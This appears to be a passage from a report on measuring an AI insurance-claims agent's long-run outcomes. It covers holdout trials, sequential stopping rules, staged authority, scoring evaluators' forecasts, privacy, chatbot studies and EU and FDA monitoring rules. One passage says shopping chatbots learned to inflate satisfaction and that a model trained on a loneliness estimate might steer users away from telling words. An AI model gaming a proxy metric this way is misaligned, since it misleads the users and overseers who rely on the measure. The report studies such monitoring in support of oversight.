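Version B had a larger advantage over the staff than version A did, although its raw results were worse. Autumn storms made the second half of the year harder for everybody. The 95% interval for the difference between these advantages is about 1.4 points either way, so chance could explain the difference. The comparison also assumes that staff worked equally well in both halves.

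Running the old and new versions at the same time gives a more precise answer. For two months, the insurer could randomly send 45% of claims to version A, 45% to version B and 10% to staff. With about 4,500 claims per version, it would measure the difference between the versions to within about 0.9 points. If it does this at every update, it can add the differences. If B beats A by 1 point and C beats B by 1 point, C is about 2 points better than A. The error in the total grows with each update, though, and after nine updates it is three times as large as after one. The insurer can avoid adding up the differences by comparing any version directly with the staff group.

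Each overlap also adds a trial for validating the early measures, much as medical researchers use past drug trials to validate theirs. Six overlaps provide only six data points, so the validation will be rough for years.

The insurer can also pool data from all the agent's versions. With six months of data from one version, it can estimate the agent's advantage over staff to within about 0.9 points. With two years of data from four versions, it can do so to within about 0.4. The pooled estimate shows whether always using the latest version, with this insurer's way of checking updates, works better than using staff, which is still useful to know after every version in the data has been replaced.

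### Setting up the programme

The insurer first writes down which outcome it will count and when. A decision fails if, within twelve months, the customer reopens the claim and receives more money, or an outside complaints body rules in the customer's favour. The insurer counts failures among March 2027 decisions at the end of March 2028. To catch overpayments, which this measure misses, the insurer also has experts re-decide a random sample of paid claims.

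For each decision, the insurer then stores:

- the model version, with its instructions and tools;
- everything the agent read, including photos and messages;
- what the agent could do alone that day, such as pay up to $500;
- the decision, and any change that staff made to it;
- the group that chance assigned the claim to, and the probability of that assignment.

The record should state how much authority the agent had, because staff who check every decision will correct some mistakes. Someone who later finds a low failure rate needs to know whether the agent achieved it alone. If customers in the agent's group ask for a person instead, the insurer should still count them in that group. Moving them to the staff group would fill it with the more difficult cases.

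The insurer next needs to link the agent's work to later records. It can see reopened claims in its own system, but complaint rulings are kept elsewhere, and a customer who switches insurers may claim for the same leak with the new one. If the insurer looks only at its own records, an agent that drives away dissatisfied customers will seem to have fewer failures.

### Checking results as they come in

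The first quarter's claims won't all have twelve-month results until the end of March 2028, fifteen months after launch. The insurer can learn something sooner by comparing the agent's claims with staff claims of the same age, using the same Kaplan–Meier method that handles recent hires. It will then want to repeat the comparison every few months, which creates a statistical problem.

At each check, the insurer divides the difference between agent and staff by its standard error. A single check against the usual threshold of 1.96 has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but if the insurer checks four times and reacts whenever the result passes 1.96, the chance rises to about 13%. Statisticians avoid this by raising the threshold, and two common rules for doing so, one by Pocock and one by O'Brien and Fleming, keep the overall chance at 5%.

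| Check | Share of the year's results available | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 25% | 2.36 | 4.05 |
| June 2028 | 50% | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| September 2028 | 75% | 2.36 | 2.34 |
| December 2028 | 100% | 2.36 | 2.02 |

Suppose that at the first check, customers have reopened 8% of the agent's 13,500 claims and 6% of the staff's 1,500. The difference is about 3 standard errors, which is enough to stop the agent under the Pocock rule but not under the O'Brien–Fleming rule. An insurer could reasonably use Pocock to stop for harm and O'Brien–Fleming to decide that the agent is better than staff, because a needless pause is easier to reverse than a year of bad decisions. Anyone who wants to check daily needs a different method, such as a confidence sequence, which stays valid however often they look but gives wider intervals.

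By March 2028 the insurer has already retired the version that did the harm, but it still has good reasons to act. The current version may share the fault, so the insurer can reduce its authority and test it on the failed claims. The insurer may also still owe money to customers whose claims the old version handled, and it can identify them from the record.

The insurer should decide in advance how the agent can earn more authority.

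| Stage | What the agent may do alone | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since staff approve every decision | Three months of files that experts have checked |
| 2 | Pay claims up to $500, and a small random sample of larger ones | Twelve-month failure rates, for small and larger claims, at most 1 point above the staff's |
| 3 | Pay claims up to $5,000 | Experts agree with nearly all of the refusals it recommends, and the twelve-month results stay good |
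| 4 | Pay or refuse claims up to $5,000 | |

The random sample in stage 2 matters because good results on stolen bicycles say little about flooded kitchens.

Version changes complicate this ladder. If developers released a new version every six months and each one went back to stage 1, none would last long enough to reach stage 3. But if every version kept its predecessor's authority, the twelve-month results would offer no protection against a bad update. A workable compromise is to let a new version keep the current stage if it passes the saved tests and staff find its decisions no worse than the old version's where the two disagree. Otherwise, it drops a stage. Early measures are then used only to decide whether an update keeps authority that was granted because of an earlier version's late results.

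### Forecasts that evaluators can be scored on

While they wait, evaluators can write down how likely they think a late result is, and the insurer can score those estimates when the result arrives. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average of (p − y)², the squared error between the forecast p and the result y, so lower scores are better. The same squared error appears in the reward for training on old loans.

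Suppose that each quarter an evaluator reads a sample of files and states the chance that the agent's claims will fail less often than the staff's. Over four quarters the evaluator says 90%, 80%, 40% and 70%. A year later, it turns out that the agent did better in every quarter except the third. The score is

(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.3²) / 4 = 0.075

Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. So would someone who always said 100%, because a single confident mistake costs a full point.

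Four forecasts are too few to show who forecasts well. Evaluators can produce thousands by forecasting individual claims, but the insurer then needs to compare their scores with the score from forecasting the average failure rate every time. If 6% of claims fail, someone who forecasts 6% for every claim scores 0.056 without reading any files, so a useful evaluator has to do better than that.

An evaluator's forecasting record can remain useful after the agent is replaced, because the evaluator may still be there. An evaluator who predicted the failures of versions A and B well is a good choice for assessing version C, but could still predict poorly if version C makes a new kind of mistake or writes more persuasive files. If the evaluator is an AI model, its developer may soon replace it too.

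### The cost to customers

If a claim costs $60 for staff to handle and $10 for the agent, sending the holdout group's 6,000 claims a year to staff costs an additional $300,000. Cutting the group to 2% of claims would save $240,000 of that but make the yearly comparison about half as precise.

The insurer's comparison also raises a question of fairness, since it gives worse service to a tenth of customers if the agent is better and to the other nine-tenths if it is worse. Random assignment is easiest to defend while nobody knows which is better, and it gets harder as results come in, especially in medicine. A hospital whose agent clearly prevents readmissions should not withhold it from a tenth of patients forever. It could instead compare each new version with the last version shown to work, though it would then have to rely on a chain of comparisons.

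Some claims should not be assigned at random. If a family has lost its roof, for example, the insurer can send the claim to whoever is fastest. The insurer should write this rule in advance and apply it before randomisation, so that it excludes the same kinds of claims from both groups.

Customers lose some privacy when their records are linked. A claim file may contain photos of a bedroom and a list of valuables, and keeping it for a year or more gives thieves longer to steal it. Removing names gives only limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity could help outsiders identify the user. The insurer can have a separate team match the records and return only whether the claim failed and when. It can also delete the photos once the result is final, but then it can't run later versions of the agent on those claims.

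Asking customers for permission is more respectful but can distort the results. If dissatisfied customers are more likely to refuse, the insurer will undercount failures.

### Long studies of chatbot users

Researchers who study how chatbots affect people face many of the same problems. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that their field should measure how people change over months of use instead of judging one conversation at a time. For example, a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may be exploring the subject, while one who mentions them in ten weekly conversations may be at greater risk. Both users may write about the same amount, so a test has to account for the time between messages.

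The paper is about people who talk to chatbots, not about agents that make decisions for them, and it reports no new experiment. It compares three ways to get long-run evidence:

- Randomised trials can show what caused a change, but those it cites last from three to twelve weeks. Participants drop out, and people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently.
- Field studies observe ordinary use by far more people. They can't establish causes, and companies own most of the data.
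- Simulated users expose nobody to harm, but over long periods the simulations drift into unrealistic situations. They also can't reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data.

Dropout is a serious difficulty. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, but only 439 (37%) answered a second survey about a year later. Suppose 30% of those 439 had got worse. The share of all 1,182 who got worse could then be anywhere from 11% to 74%, depending on what happened to the others. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who left. An insurer is better placed because it can look up reopened claims without surveying customers.

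The results are also hard to attribute. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues that randomly assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) adds that users have many other influences, so it is difficult to connect a late outcome to any particular behaviour of the model. After a year, the developer has probably changed the model as well.

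Mitchell and colleagues would like developers to turn long-run measures into rewards for training. Some of these measures would estimate a person's state of mind from what they type, and the researchers warn that such estimates can be weak without validation. A model trained to lower an estimate of loneliness might learn to steer people away from the words that raise it, much as the shopping chatbots learned to raise satisfaction.

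Consent also needs more thought in long studies, because someone who agrees in January may not foresee what they will tell a chatbot in September. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants revise their choices as a study goes on. An insurer could similarly ask customers for consent again before using their files for a new purpose.

### Whether the logs last long enough

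The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The Act also requires logs. Most of its rules for these systems don't apply yet because the European Union adopted a regulation in July 2026 that postponed them.

| | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
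| Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| European Commission's template for monitoring plans | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |

The template for monitoring plans has also become weaker. The European Union (2024) originally required the Commission to set binding rules for what a plan must contain, but the new text calls only for guidance.

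Articles 19 and 26 of the 2024 Act require developers and the organisations that use their systems to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months is long enough to investigate why a patient returned to hospital within 90 days, but too short for a loan that defaults in its second year and possibly for a benefit decision that a judge overturns after seven months. Michigan reviewed fraud findings more than three years old, which would have been much harder without the files. A regulator could argue that, to suit the system's purpose, a lender's logs should last as long as its loans, but a lender that wants to save on storage will probably point to the six-month minimum.

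Even a log that survives may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. The Act requires logs to record events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but a later version of the system would need the complete file to decide the case again.

Enforcement rules cover a longer period. The EU's AI Office, which supervises many systems whose developer also built the underlying model, can impose fines for up to five years after a violation ends. It can order a company to keep all the data needed for an investigation, but it cannot recover logs the company deleted in month seven.

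Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a new model counts as a significant change, an agent that gets one every few months would soon lose the exemption. The invented insurer would probably fall outside the high-risk rules because its agent handles household claims, and the only insurance uses on the Act's list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover.

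In the United States, the FDA regulates AI in medical devices and is still deciding how to monitor it. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance recommending that manufacturers plan how to monitor a device's performance after it reaches the market. An FDA planning list gave the final version of that guidance second-tier priority, though AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency has also asked outsiders how to measure real-world performance and what should trigger a response, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

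The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes an existing FDA rule that deals directly with version changes. A manufacturer can agree with the agency on a plan for future changes, then make them without applying again, as long as the device stays safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for each change. These requirements let a regulator keep up with frequent updates, but a new version that meets them has shown only a good early result.

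Better follow-up may come from hospitals. On 3 December, ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. It is looking for hospitals to help design the method, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also advised buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. The insurer needs to decide the same things, because a stopping rule is useless if nobody has authority to stop the agent.

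NIST's work surveys difficulties rather than setting rules. Rao and colleagues drew on the three workshops and 87 papers, and sorted monitoring into six kinds, including checks on whether a system still works as intended, whether it is secure and whether it follows the law. None of the six deals specifically with how individual decisions turn out months later. Workshop participants said trusted standards were missing, and one found it unclear what anyone was supposed to do after detecting an anomaly.

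### Holding back pay until results arrive

Employers have long had to pay workers before knowing how the workers' decisions turn out. Some defer part of a bonus for several years. Others take back money they have already paid, a practice called clawback. Life insurers, for example, commonly recover part of a salesperson's commission if the customer soon cancels the policy. US stock exchanges now require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses based on financial results that the company later had to correct.

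Deferring a reward gives an employer time to see the result, but the evidence for doing so is mixed. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) describes an experiment in which Indian loan officers assessed real past applications. Strong rewards for good loans made the officers examine files more carefully and lend more profitably, but the effect was weaker when payment was delayed.

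Clawback can lead managers to replace one way of manipulating profits with another. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) compared companies that adopted clawback voluntarily with similar companies that did not. Managers at the adopting companies did less to raise reported profits through accounting choices, which can lead to a correction and a lost bonus, and more through business decisions that clawback does not cover, such as cutting research spending. Profitability and share performance improved at first, but the trend reversed after three years.

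An insurer can't withhold a bonus from an AI agent, so it would have to hold back part of the developer's fee instead. That gives the developer a reason to care about late failures and to help investigate a version it no longer sells. It also gives the developer a reason to make claims harder to reopen, so the insurer should control that process itself. A small developer may not be able to wait a year for the withheld money.

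Chance also affects whether the insurer pays the withheld fee. Suppose it keeps the fee if a version's failure rate over six months is more than 1 percentage point above the staff's. It would then keep the fee only about 1% of the time for a version exactly as good as the staff, but would still pay it half the time for a version that is truly 1 point worse.
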